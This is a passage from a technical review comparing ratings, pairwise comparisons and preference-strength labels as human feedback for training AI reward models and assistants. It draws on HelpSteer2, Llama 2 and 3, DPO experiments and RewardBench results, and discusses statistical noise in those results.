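| Both machines, no range given | $228 | $204 |
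| One machine, no range given | $212 | $256 |
| Both machines, range given | $222 | $186 |
| One machine, range given | $222 | $177 |

Without the range, students who saw one machine could not tell whether 0.01% was good, so they relied on the number of discs. Seeing both machines made the difference in sound quality clear. Giving students the range had much the same effect, and the reversal disappeared. Hsee and colleagues explain this with the evaluability hypothesis, which is that features that are hard to judge alone count for more when people can compare.

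AI responses have many such features. Suppose a user asks which medicines interact with a drug. One answer lists five in clumsy prose, and the other lists three in polished prose. A rater who isn't a pharmacist and sees only the polished answer may find nothing wrong with it. If the rater sees both answers, the omissions are obvious, or the rater at least knows which medicines to look up.

NVIDIA's level definitions should reduce this problem as the distortion range did, by defining what a good or bad score means. But even when a definition requires a complete answer, raters still have to work out what a particular response is missing.

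The results of a third task in the study by Bansal and colleagues fit the hypothesis. Raters saw both responses in a pair and scored each from 1 to 7. When the researchers converted these scores into wins and ties, the results disagreed with those from separately collected ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. This disagreement was almost as large as that between ratings and choices, even though both sets of ratings used the same scale. Seeing the alternative may therefore matter more than being asked to choose, though ordinary inconsistency could again account for much of the disagreement.

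Hsee and colleagues note that a person who judges options one after another may remember the earlier ones, so the result lies somewhere between separate and joint evaluation. HelpSteer2's scores also fall between the two. In the original HelpSteer, raters scored each response independently, which is closer to separate evaluation. Those ratings should therefore be worse at predicting choices, but NVIDIA didn't collect comparisons for that dataset.

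None of this establishes that comparisons give the right answer. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that the reversals leave open whether either way of judging is reliable. Rating responses alone is closer to how users normally see them, but a comparison may reveal a missing drug interaction, which a developer should want raters to catch because it can harm a user who never notices it. Comparison may also lead raters to choose a response for its slightly livelier opening sentence, even though nobody reading either response alone would have cared.

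### What survey researchers found

Survey researchers had compared the two formats decades earlier. *The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) used an experiment in the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey in the United States. The experiment asked about 13 qualities that people might want in a child, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity. Some respondents picked the three most and three least desirable qualities, then the best and worst of those. Others rated the importance of each quality on five levels.

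On average, the two formats gave nearly the same order. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a report on the same experiment, gives a correlation of 0.966 between the two orders among parents. But the patterns across individuals were quite different. Parents who ranked independence high tended to rank obedience and good manners lower, whereas parents who rated one of these groups of qualities highly tended to rate the other highly too, with a correlation of 0.68.

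Occupation, education, income, race and religion explained 44% of the variation in how far parents' rankings favoured independence over conformity, but only 27% when the researchers derived the same contrast from ratings. According to the report, this may be because some parents rated everything higher than others did, which masked the trade-off. But the ranking format creates some of the opposition between independence and conformity, because moving one quality up necessarily moves another down.

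In *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, Krosnick and Alwin (1988) tested this explanation by removing people who had rated the qualities almost alike. The remaining ratings gave results similar to the rankings. Krosnick and Alwin concluded that ranking may be the better method for measuring values, because rating lets people avoid hard choices by giving everything a high score.

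A rater who gives two AI responses the same score may be avoiding a choice in this way. But the parallel is limited, because parents were reporting their own priorities, while NVIDIA's raters were checking text against definitions. Two correct and complete answers should both get a 4 for correctness, so a tie between them is accurate. A later preference between them is about something the correctness scale wasn't meant to measure.

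Developers could also borrow a technique from surveys and have raters choose before they rate. People who pick their most and least important values before rating the whole list spread their ratings out more than people who only rate. NVIDIA's raters scored the responses first and then compared them. Choosing the better response first might have produced fewer tied scores, but it would have made their ratings even less independent of the comparison.

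### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The closest recent tests used paintings or AI judges. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, experts judging Chinese paintings agreed more on comparisons than on ratings, even with equal numbers of judgments. Both formats still recovered large differences in quality. The experts had discussed which paintings were of high, medium or low quality, and comparisons correctly ordered sets of three paintings, one from each tier, 92% of the time, while ratings did so 86% of the time. This fits the NVIDIA data, where strong preferences almost always matched large score differences and most mismatches involved close pairs.

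*PersEvalBench* (2026) had five AI models judge 403 pairs in which one response made appropriate use of what the assistant knew about the user and the other didn't. When the models scored each response alone from 1 to 5, the better response got the higher score in 63.0% of pairs, the same score in 35.9% and the lower score in 1.1%. When the models compared the two responses directly, they picked the better one 89.0% of the time.

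Breaking the rating ties by coin toss would have given the correct choice in about 81% of pairs, so the comparisons contained real information about pairs that the ratings left tied. The comparisons also favored the wrong response 11% of the time, far more often than the ratings reversed the order. Comparisons were better for a developer who needs a winner for every pair, but a developer who could discard more than a third of the pairs would have got more accurate labels from the ratings.

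The advantage of comparisons can also be small. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) tested how well two AI models could reproduce the order of people's ratings of news items. Each model's agreement with that order was between zero and about four percentage points higher when it compared items than when it scored them one at a time. The human judgments were themselves ratings, which made this a demanding test for comparisons.

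*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides data for a better test with human raters and text responses. It includes 25 ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts, and 25 preference-strength labels for each of 500 pairs of responses to the same prompts. Where the two sets cover the same responses, averaging over 25 people would remove much of the noise that makes the result from Bansal and colleagues hard to interpret.

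### Judging the finished model

The choice of format can also affect which trained model seems better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions. Crowdworkers judged the picks against responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

When people compared responses directly, random Alpaca responses won 33.9% of comparisons, the rating-trained reward model's picks won 39.2%, and the comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1%. When people rated the responses separately and the higher score counted as a win, the rating-trained model's picks had a win rate 5.0 points above that of random responses, and the comparison-trained model's picks were 4.3 points above it.

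Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours the model trained on the same format. The human results support this only for comparisons, which favoured the comparison-trained model by about 6 points. Under ratings, the two models differed by 0.7 points on 553 instructions, which could easily be chance. The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5-Turbo did the judging and the researchers used a different type of reward model. The rating-trained model then led by 47.7% to 42.0% under ratings and trailed by 43.9% to 47.3% under comparisons. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied the training data, so any quirk in how it rates or compares would have favoured the matching model in both training and judging.

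A developer testing a change in data format should therefore evaluate the new model in both formats. Otherwise it may win only because the evaluators answered the same kind of question as the raters whose judgments were used to train it.

### Turning one format into the other

Developers who have only ratings often convert them to preferences by treating the higher-rated response as the winner. Wang and colleagues tried this in early experiments and found the results "comparatively lackluster" for training Bradley-Terry models, though they published no figures. In slides about the work, they say that adapting ratings this way "is not sufficient".

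Ties are one reason the formats can give different verdicts. A tied pair has no winner, so developers usually discard it. This would remove about 27% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 57.4% of the pairs that GPT-3.5-Turbo rated. People do have a preference in many of these pairs, and because the responses are close, a reward model could learn finer distinctions from them.

Bansal and colleagues' results are less discouraging. They trained two reward models with the same Bradley-Terry loss, one on real comparisons and one on ratings converted to comparisons. GPT-3.5-Turbo favoured the model trained on real comparisons by 47.3% to 45% when it judged by comparison, and the model trained on converted ratings by 46% to 42% when it judged by rating. Because both models used the same loss, the training method can't be the cause of the earlier pattern.

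Comparisons can't fully replace ratings either, because they don't show whether the winner is any good. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* combines the two. Comparisons give each painting a score $q$ on an arbitrary scale, and paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on serve as anchors. The researchers then convert every score to the 1 to 5 scale with

$$\hat{s} = 1 + 4\,\sigma(aq + b)$$

where they choose $a$ and $b$ to fit the anchors. Suppose a painting with $q=-1$ has an agreed rating of 2, and one with $q=1$ has an agreed rating of 4. Then $b$ is 0 and $a$ is about 1.1, so a painting with $q=2$ gets a 4.6. Raters who would have given both of the better paintings a 4 can still separate them by comparing, and the anchors keep the scores tied to the experts' scale.

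The researchers used two statistical methods to build scores in this way, and the two sets of scores agreed on 98.5% of pairwise verdicts. Without anchors, the average difference between the two sets rose from 0.16 to 0.28 points. The shared anchors guarantee some of this agreement, so it shows that the scores are stable but not that they are correct. For AI responses, a developer could collect careful ratings for a few anchor responses and use comparisons for the rest, but each prompt would need a link to the common scale, such as its own anchor response.

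## Whether the extra detail improves the trained model

Strength labels and attribute ratings take raters longer than a binary choice, so developers want to know whether they lead to a better reward model or assistant. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by training models with and without the extra detail. Most gains on reward-model benchmarks have been a point or two, often too small to distinguish from chance, and they depend heavily on how the training uses the detail.

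### Margins in Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta trained three versions of Llama 2's helpfulness reward model, one without margins and one with each of its two sets of margins. The table shows how often each version gave the higher score to the response raters had chosen, on pairs not used in training.

| Strength label | No margin (%) | Small margins (%) | Large margins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
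| Better | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| All pairs | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

Margins raised overall accuracy by half a point at most. Meta tested on 14,000 pairs, 1,000 held out from each of its 14 batches, so an accuracy near 63% has a sampling error of about 0.4 points. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this error suggests because all three versions judged the same pairs.

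The gain was largest for the strongest labels. On "significantly better" pairs, the large margins cut the error rate from 20.9% to 19.3%, and Meta considered accuracy on these pairs the most important for improving the assistant. But the large margins did slightly worse than no margin on the pairs rated closest in quality, and they split the reward scores into a high cluster and a low one. If most responses score near one of two extremes, making a good response slightly better barely raises its score, so reinforcement learning does little to encourage such improvements.

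Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the improvements diminished as the data grew. Defenders of binary choice would expect this, because a reward model with more comparisons can infer more about preference strength by pooling similar pairs. But this finding applies only to margins, and Meta still used preference strength to filter out pairs with similar responses before training. Raters' choices on such pairs are close to random, so discarding the pairs probably removes more noise than information.

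Other researchers estimate the margin instead of asking raters for it. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) proposes basing margins on the reward model's own confidence, as a substitute for expensive human labels. Chittepu and colleagues review several related methods, including one that multiplies each pair's loss by a gap that another reward model predicts. If these estimates work as well as raters' strength labels, developers have less reason to pay for the labels.

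### Removing HelpSteer's attributes

NVIDIA's first test of attribute ratings used SteerLM, a method that trains an assistant to write responses that match requested scores. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B this way in 2023, then repeated the training without some attributes. Their main measure was MT-Bench, 80 two-part questions on which GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10. They also used TruthfulQA, which measures how much probability a model assigns to true answers over false ones.

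| Attribute removed | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.54 | 56.1 | 1,193 |
| Helpfulness | 7.17 | 57.5 | 1,086 |
| Correctness | 6.92 | 54.7 | 1,175 |
| Coherence | 7.13 | 53.8 | 1,170 |
| Complexity | 7.12 | 53.7 | 1,143 |
| Verbosity | 7.07 | 52.2 | 1,022 |
| All five | 6.90 | 53.9 | 825 |

Every removal lowered the MT-Bench score, and removing correctness alone lowered it almost as much as removing all five attributes. Oddly, the five separate losses add up to 2.29 points, more than three times the 0.64 points lost when all five were removed. If the attributes duplicated one another, removing any one of them should have made little difference, because the others would have compensated. Perhaps they work only in combination. A simpler explanation is that the 7.54 was partly luck, which would make every attribute look useful because each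 loss is measured from that score.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that removing an attribute worsens the measure designed for it. The verbosity result supports this, since responses shortened most when that attribute was removed. But the conclusion fits correctness poorly, because removing verbosity, complexity or coherence lowered TruthfulQA scores more than removing correctness did.

The case for having some rating is stronger. The "all five" model still used the older Open Assistant ratings, such as quality and humour. When the researchers removed those too, the score fell to 6.29, because the model then learned to imitate good and bad responses alike. A single quality score might have prevented much of this loss, but the researchers didn't train a version with helpfulness alone.

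The full model also did well against Llama 2 70B Chat, which Meta had trained on 1.4 million comparisons. Volunteers who ranked the two assistants' answers preferred NVIDIA's 57.5% of the time, although HelpSteer has only about 37,000 rated responses. Attribute ratings can therefore produce a competitive assistant, but this comparison doesn't show that they are a better format, because the two companies used different prompts, responses and training methods.

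### NVIDIA's matched comparison

Researchers need ratings and comparisons of the same responses to isolate the effect of the format. In 2024, Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer2, which has both, to train several reward models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs in four categories. The overall score is the average of the four category scores.

| What the model learned from | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
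|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Strength labels as margins | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Strength labels as multipliers | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| All five attribute ratings | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then multipliers | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

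The best model trained on comparisons and the best one trained on ratings were only 0.3 points apart. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format hardly matters as long as the training uses all the information in the labels. Strength labels helped when they were used to multiply the loss on each comparison, but not when they were used to set the margin by which the preferred response should outscore the other.

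They explain the multiplier's advantage by comparing the losses for a pair marked "much better". If the model already scores the better response 1 point higher, the margin gives the larger loss. If the model scores the worse response 3 points higher, the loss is 6.00 with a margin and 9.15 with a multiplier. The multiplier therefore concentrates training on serious mistakes, while the margin also trains the model strongly on pairs it already ranks correctly.

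Wang and colleagues suggest that the multiplier also reduces the effect of raters' mistakes, which are more common when a preference is slight. It gives slight preferences only a third of the weight of strong ones. If so, strength labels help by marking which choices are reliable, much as Meta's filter did for Llama 3, and a developer could get the same benefit from any good measure of reliability, such as agreement between raters.

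The highest score came from training on helpfulness ratings first and then on strength labels with the multiplier. A final step that extrapolated the change in the model's parameters raised the score to 94.1, which put the model first among more than 140 on the benchmark's leaderboard in October 2024. A model trained in the reverse order scored 92.2. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower score to the Bradley-Terry model's outputs, which ranged from about −35 to 5 and so produced huge errors when the second stage trained the model to predict ratings from 0 to 4.

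The comparisons seem to have added information that the ratings lacked. When NVIDIA replaced the strength labels in the second stage with differences between helpfulness ratings, the score was 92.9, no better than the 93.0 from the first stage alone.

### How far to trust these differences

A score near 92% on 2,985 pairs has a sampling error of about half a point, and an accidental test suggests that retraining adds further variation. After NVIDIA submitted its results, RewardBench's maintainer reported that 42 of the roughly 10,000 HelpSteer2 prompts shared a phrase with prompts in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues removed them and retrained the two-stage model, and its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. Many of the 42 prompts shared only a stock opening with the benchmark, so removing them was a nearly irrelevant change to the data, yet the 0.4-point drop was a third of the multiplier's advantage.

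For each method, the researchers also tried three learning rates, tested several saved versions of the model on RewardBench, and reported the highest score. Scores selected this way tend to be too high, although every method benefited from the selection.

The five-attribute model benefited most, because NVIDIA also used RewardBench to choose how much each attribute should count. NVIDIA tried weights from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives more than four million combinations. Even with this advantage, the model scored 0.6 points below the one trained on helpfulness alone.

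The data and computing were also not fully matched. The regression models learned from about 20,000 rated responses, while the comparison models used 6,766 pairs, or about 13,500 responses, because NVIDIA had dropped disputed pairs and near-ties. NVIDIA also trained the regression models for two passes through the data instead of one, using about three times as much computing. These differences could easily account for the 0.3-point gap between the best single-stage models.

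Removing disagreement among raters from the labels helped about as much as using preference strength. When NVIDIA kept the most disputed pairs, the two-stage model's RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. When it also averaged every rater's judgment instead of the three most similar, the score fell further, to 92.3. A developer with a fixed budget might gain as much from more raters per pair as from more detailed questions. These filters also remove genuine differences in taste, and RewardBench can't measure that loss because it gives every pair a single correct winner.

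### Attributes as training signal and as explanation

NVIDIA's comparison gives little reason to collect four extra attributes only to improve a reward model's overall accuracy. In HelpSteer2, correctness ratings nearly duplicate helpfulness ratings, while the other three attributes are much less closely related to helpfulness. The five-attribute model did have the highest Chat Hard score of any single-stage model, at 85.5. Wang and colleagues consider this category the closest to their training data, so the extra ratings may have helped there, but the weights were tuned on the benchmark, which could also explain the result.

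Answering the other four questions may still have improved the helpfulness ratings, since Hosking and colleagues found that checking for particular faults changes raters' overall ratings. The comparison therefore shows that the reward model didn't need the other four scores, but it doesn't show whether raters would judge helpfulness as well without those questions. To find out, NVIDIA would need helpfulness ratings of the same responses from people who had never seen the attribute questions.

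Attribute scores are also useful after training. If a reward model predicts them, a developer can see, for example, that a response scored badly because it was inaccurate, even if predicting them doesn't make the model better at picking the preferred response.

NVIDIA's experiment with written justifications had a similar result. Wang and colleagues trained models to compare two responses by writing a justification like the raters' and then naming the winner. These models scored 88.1 on RewardBench, slightly below the 90.0 of models trained to name only the winner, even though a person would find the justifications informative. The researchers caution that they had only about 6,600 tasks and that raters had written the justifications in no fixed format.

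Filtering training data by attribute scores can make the trained model worse, as Meta found with Llama 3. An earlier version of the model gave coding responses one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta kept only those with both. Benchmark performance initially fell, mainly because the filter removed too many difficult prompts. Meta recovered by revising responses to some of the hardest prompts until they earned both points. A strict minimum on human ratings could also remove hard prompts.

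### From reward model to assistant

A better reward model is useful only if it leads to a better assistant. Wang and colleagues tested strength labels more directly by training assistants on the HelpSteer2 comparisons with DPO, which doesn't use a reward model. They tried three versions of the loss and had GPT-4 models judge the results on benchmarks including AlpacaEval, in a version that adjusts win rates for response length, and Arena-Hard, which uses difficult prompts from real users.

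| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 70B Instruct) | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO, choices only | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| DPO, margins | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| DPO, multipliers | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |
| DPO, ratings converted to choices | 8.61 | 32.6 | 47.7 |

The first three DPO versions are effectively tied. The multiplier led plain DPO by 0.1 points on Arena-Hard, where the margin of error is nearly 3 points, and by 0.6 points on AlpacaEval, where each score has a standard error of about 1.7. Wang and colleagues still say that the multiplier performed best and take this as a sign that preference strength matters.

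The last row shows a much clearer difference. An assistant trained on choices that NVIDIA derived from helpfulness ratings scored 7.8 points lower on AlpacaEval and 5.1 lower on Arena-Hard than one trained on raters' actual choices. For DPO, then, asking raters to compare the responses improved the assistant, but also asking how strongly they preferred the winner had almost no effect.

The training algorithm mattered far more than either. NVIDIA used its best reward model with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE. The assistant trained with PPO scored 58.6% on Arena-Hard, and the one trained with REINFORCE scored 85.0%. The REINFORCE assistant wrote longer responses, which AI judges often favour, but it also led by nearly 14 points on AlpacaEval.

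### Learned thresholds and other recent methods

Researchers haven't agreed on how to turn strength labels into numbers. NVIDIA multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3, while *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a version that uses 1, 3 and 10. That version derives preference strength from grades on single responses, so a good response paired with a bad one gets a weight of 10 and two good responses get 1. The plain Bradley-Terry loss also remains in use. NVIDIA used it to train a 72-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons, as described in *Nemotron-Cascade* (December 2025).

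In 2026, Afsharrad and colleagues compared their learned thresholds with margins, multipliers and soft labels, using two datasets and three small starting models. The table shows average RewardBench scores, with symmetric thresholds in the last column.

| Dataset and starting model | Margin | Multiplier | Soft label | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama 8B | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
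| HelpSteer2, Mistral 7B | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr 7B | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama 8B | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral 7B | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr 7B | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |
| Average of the six | 75.4 | 76.8 | 73.8 | 78.5 |

Learned thresholds had the best average, 1.7 points ahead of the multiplier. On RM-Bench, a second benchmark, they averaged 63.8, followed by the margin at 62.8. Across both benchmarks, they were the best method in 7 of 12 cases, so a developer with one model and one dataset couldn't count on an improvement.

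The results also weaken NVIDIA's finding that multipliers work better than margins. The multiplier scored higher in five of the six comparisons on RewardBench, but the margin scored higher in four of the six on RM-Bench. With HelpSteer2 and Llama 8B, the margin scored higher on both benchmarks.

Much of this variation may be noise. The Mistral and Zephyr starting points are both fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, yet soft labels on HelpSteer2 scored 69.4 with one and 80.7 with the other. Afsharrad and colleagues used a single random seed, so differences of a few points between methods could change if they retrained the models.

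Afsharrad and colleagues report plain Bradley-Terry only in an analysis of errors, not in their main results, although a developer would need that comparison to decide whether to collect strength labels at all. With Llama 8B and HelpSteer2, the plain model misranked 433 RewardBench pairs and the model with learned thresholds misranked 282, or 35% fewer. This is a much larger gain than NVIDIA found, but it comes from one pair of models. The plain model may also have been at a disadvantage, because the models were trained for up to eight passes through the data and NVIDIA found that Bradley-Terry models overfit after one. However, the researchers used validation data to select each model's best saved version, which should have limited any overfitting.

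The paper also reports that the plain model made more severe mistakes, favouring the wrong response by an average of 3.83 points, compared with 0.50 for the model with learned thresholds. These averages are hard to interpret without knowing each model's usual reward gaps. Multiplying all of a model's scores by five would make every mistake five times as large by this measure without changing the model's rankings, and the penalty on large thresholds keeps the second model's scores small.

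### How much of the grade the model uses

The model with learned thresholds predicted 60.2% of strength labels exactly and 95.7% within one level on the HelpSteer2 pairs used to train it. On new pairs, these figures fell to 29.7% and 72.5%. This means much of what it learned about exact strength labels didn't apply to new pairs. A similar model did better on new pairs from the larger HelpSteer3 dataset, predicting about 55% of labels exactly and about 85% within one level.

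The model's accuracy to within one level could come mostly from predicting which response won. In HelpSteer2, about 78% of pairs have a winner. Suppose a model picks the right winner in 85% of those pairs and always predicts "better", the middle strength. It will be within one level on about 66% of all pairs without distinguishing between strengths. The real model scored 6 or 7 points higher, which might reflect an ability to predict strength or just an ability to recognise ties.

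Afsharrad and colleagues also deliberately added errors to the training labels. In one test they moved labels one level in a random direction, and in the other they replaced labels with random ones. The table shows the resulting RewardBench averages.

| Share of labels altered | Moved one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
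| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

Moving every label by one level made no difference, while replacing every label with a random one destroyed nearly all the information. A one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference, but it never makes the losing response win, whereas a random label favours the wrong response three times in seven.

The benchmark score therefore depends mainly on which response won, and raters don't need to distinguish precisely between neighbouring strength levels. Strength may still be useful. The upward and downward shifts roughly cancel out, so a model trained on many similar pairs can learn that medical errors get stronger labels than typos. Shuffling the strengths among pairs while keeping every winner would test more directly whether strength helps.

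Kaufmann and colleagues ran a similar test with ResponseRank. Ranking the comparisons at random reduced performance much more than ranking them by raters' own strength labels improved it.

The table also gives a sense of the noise in these experiments. The score was 80.8 with three-quarters of the labels moved and 84.6 with all of them moved, although corrupting more labels shouldn't raise the score. That difference of nearly 4 points is larger than the average lead of learned thresholds over the multiplier.

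### Margins adjusted for each prompt

A fixed margin treats "much better" the same way on every prompt, even if raters' verdicts are much less certain on some prompts than on others. In September 2026, Khorasani and colleagues proposed dividing by a scale $q$ that depends on the prompt:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{s-m}{q}\right)$$

The method builds on DPO, so the reward gap $s$ comes from how much the assistant's probabilities for the two responses have changed since the start of training. The margin $m$ comes from the strength label. If $s$ is 1 and $m$ is 3, the gradient that widens the gap has a magnitude of 0.88 when the scale $q$ is 1 and 0.37 when $q$ is 2. The target gap is 3 in both cases, but the larger scale weakens the push towards it.

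To estimate $q$, the researchers divide the prompts into five groups and train five trial assistants, each on four of the groups. For each pair, they use the trial assistant that wasn't trained on its prompt to measure how far the reward gap is from the margin. They then train a small network to predict a scale between 0.5 and 2 from features of the prompt, with larger scales for the kinds of prompt on which gaps tend to fall short. They keep these scales fixed when training the final assistant.

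The network has to pool information across prompts because it can't infer both the true gap and the scale from a single comparison. Khorasani and colleagues also warn that a large scale may reflect an unclear or difficult task, or errors by the trial assistants. Another version divides each response's reward by the response's length, because long responses can otherwise produce large gaps merely by containing more words.

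The table shows how often assistants trained on HelpSteer3 beat ordinary DPO on 800 new prompts, according to Skywork, a separate reward model. SimPO is an existing method that adjusts for length but doesn't use strength labels.

| Method | Wins with Llama 1B (%) | Wins with Llama 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margins | 50.6 | 54.8 |
| SimPO | 51.2 | 58.9 |
| Margins with a prompt scale | 55.9 | 55.8 |
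| Margins with a prompt scale and length adjustment | 61.5 | 65.3 |

Fixed margins made no detectable difference to the small model but gave the larger one a modest advantage, with a 95% interval from 51.4% to 58.2%. Most of the improvement in the last row came from combining the other two changes. With the length adjustment but no prompt scale, the 8B assistant won only 56.6% of the time, less often than SimPO.

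It isn't clear how much the strength labels contributed to the best result. The main comparisons don't include a version with the prompt scale and length adjustment but no margins, and SimPO, which doesn't use strength labels, can beat fixed margins. The overall improvement also appears with a different judge. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 compared the 8B assistants' answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After a correction for length, the full method won 21.6% of the time, the version without a prompt scale 17.8%, and ordinary DPO 16.4%.

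Khorasani and colleagues trained each assistant with one random seed and didn't fully retune the competing methods. Their method also needs five extra training runs, which a developer could instead use to tune ordinary DPO.

### Tests that count only the winner

RewardBench and RM-Bench mark a reward model correct whenever it scores the better response higher, by any amount. A model that scores a response 8 points lower for a dangerous medical error and 0.2 points lower for a typo gets the same credit as one that takes off 2 points for each. If strength labels mainly improve the sizes of these gaps, the benchmarks will miss most of the benefit. The gains they detect come from the model identifying the better response more often, which may happen more because training gives less weight to unreliable verdicts than because the model learns how much each difference matters.

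The benchmark's labels for which response is better are also open to question. In the Chat Hard category, NVIDIA's best model scored 85.7, while the leading Skywork reward model scored 91.4. Wang and colleagues found that their model was within 2.2 points of Skywork's on the parts labelled by people, but 10.8 to 19.2 points behind on the parts labelled by GPT-4. Skywork's training data included GPT-4's judgments, which may explain its lead. The source of a benchmark's labels can therefore affect a model's score more than the format of the model's training data.

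One remedy is to give more weight to pairs where a mistake matters more, as Whitfill and Slocum did using the amounts raters stated. Another is to run the same reinforcement learning with reward models that differ only in their loss and compare the resulting assistants. Reinforcement learning uses the sizes of the gaps between rewards, so any benefit from learning them correctly should appear in the assistants. NVIDIA used only its best reward model for its main reinforcement learning runs. When it repeated PPO with an older regression model trained on HelpSteer2 ratings, the assistant scored 49.3% on Arena-Hard instead of 58.6%. However, the older reward model was also built on an earlier version of Llama.
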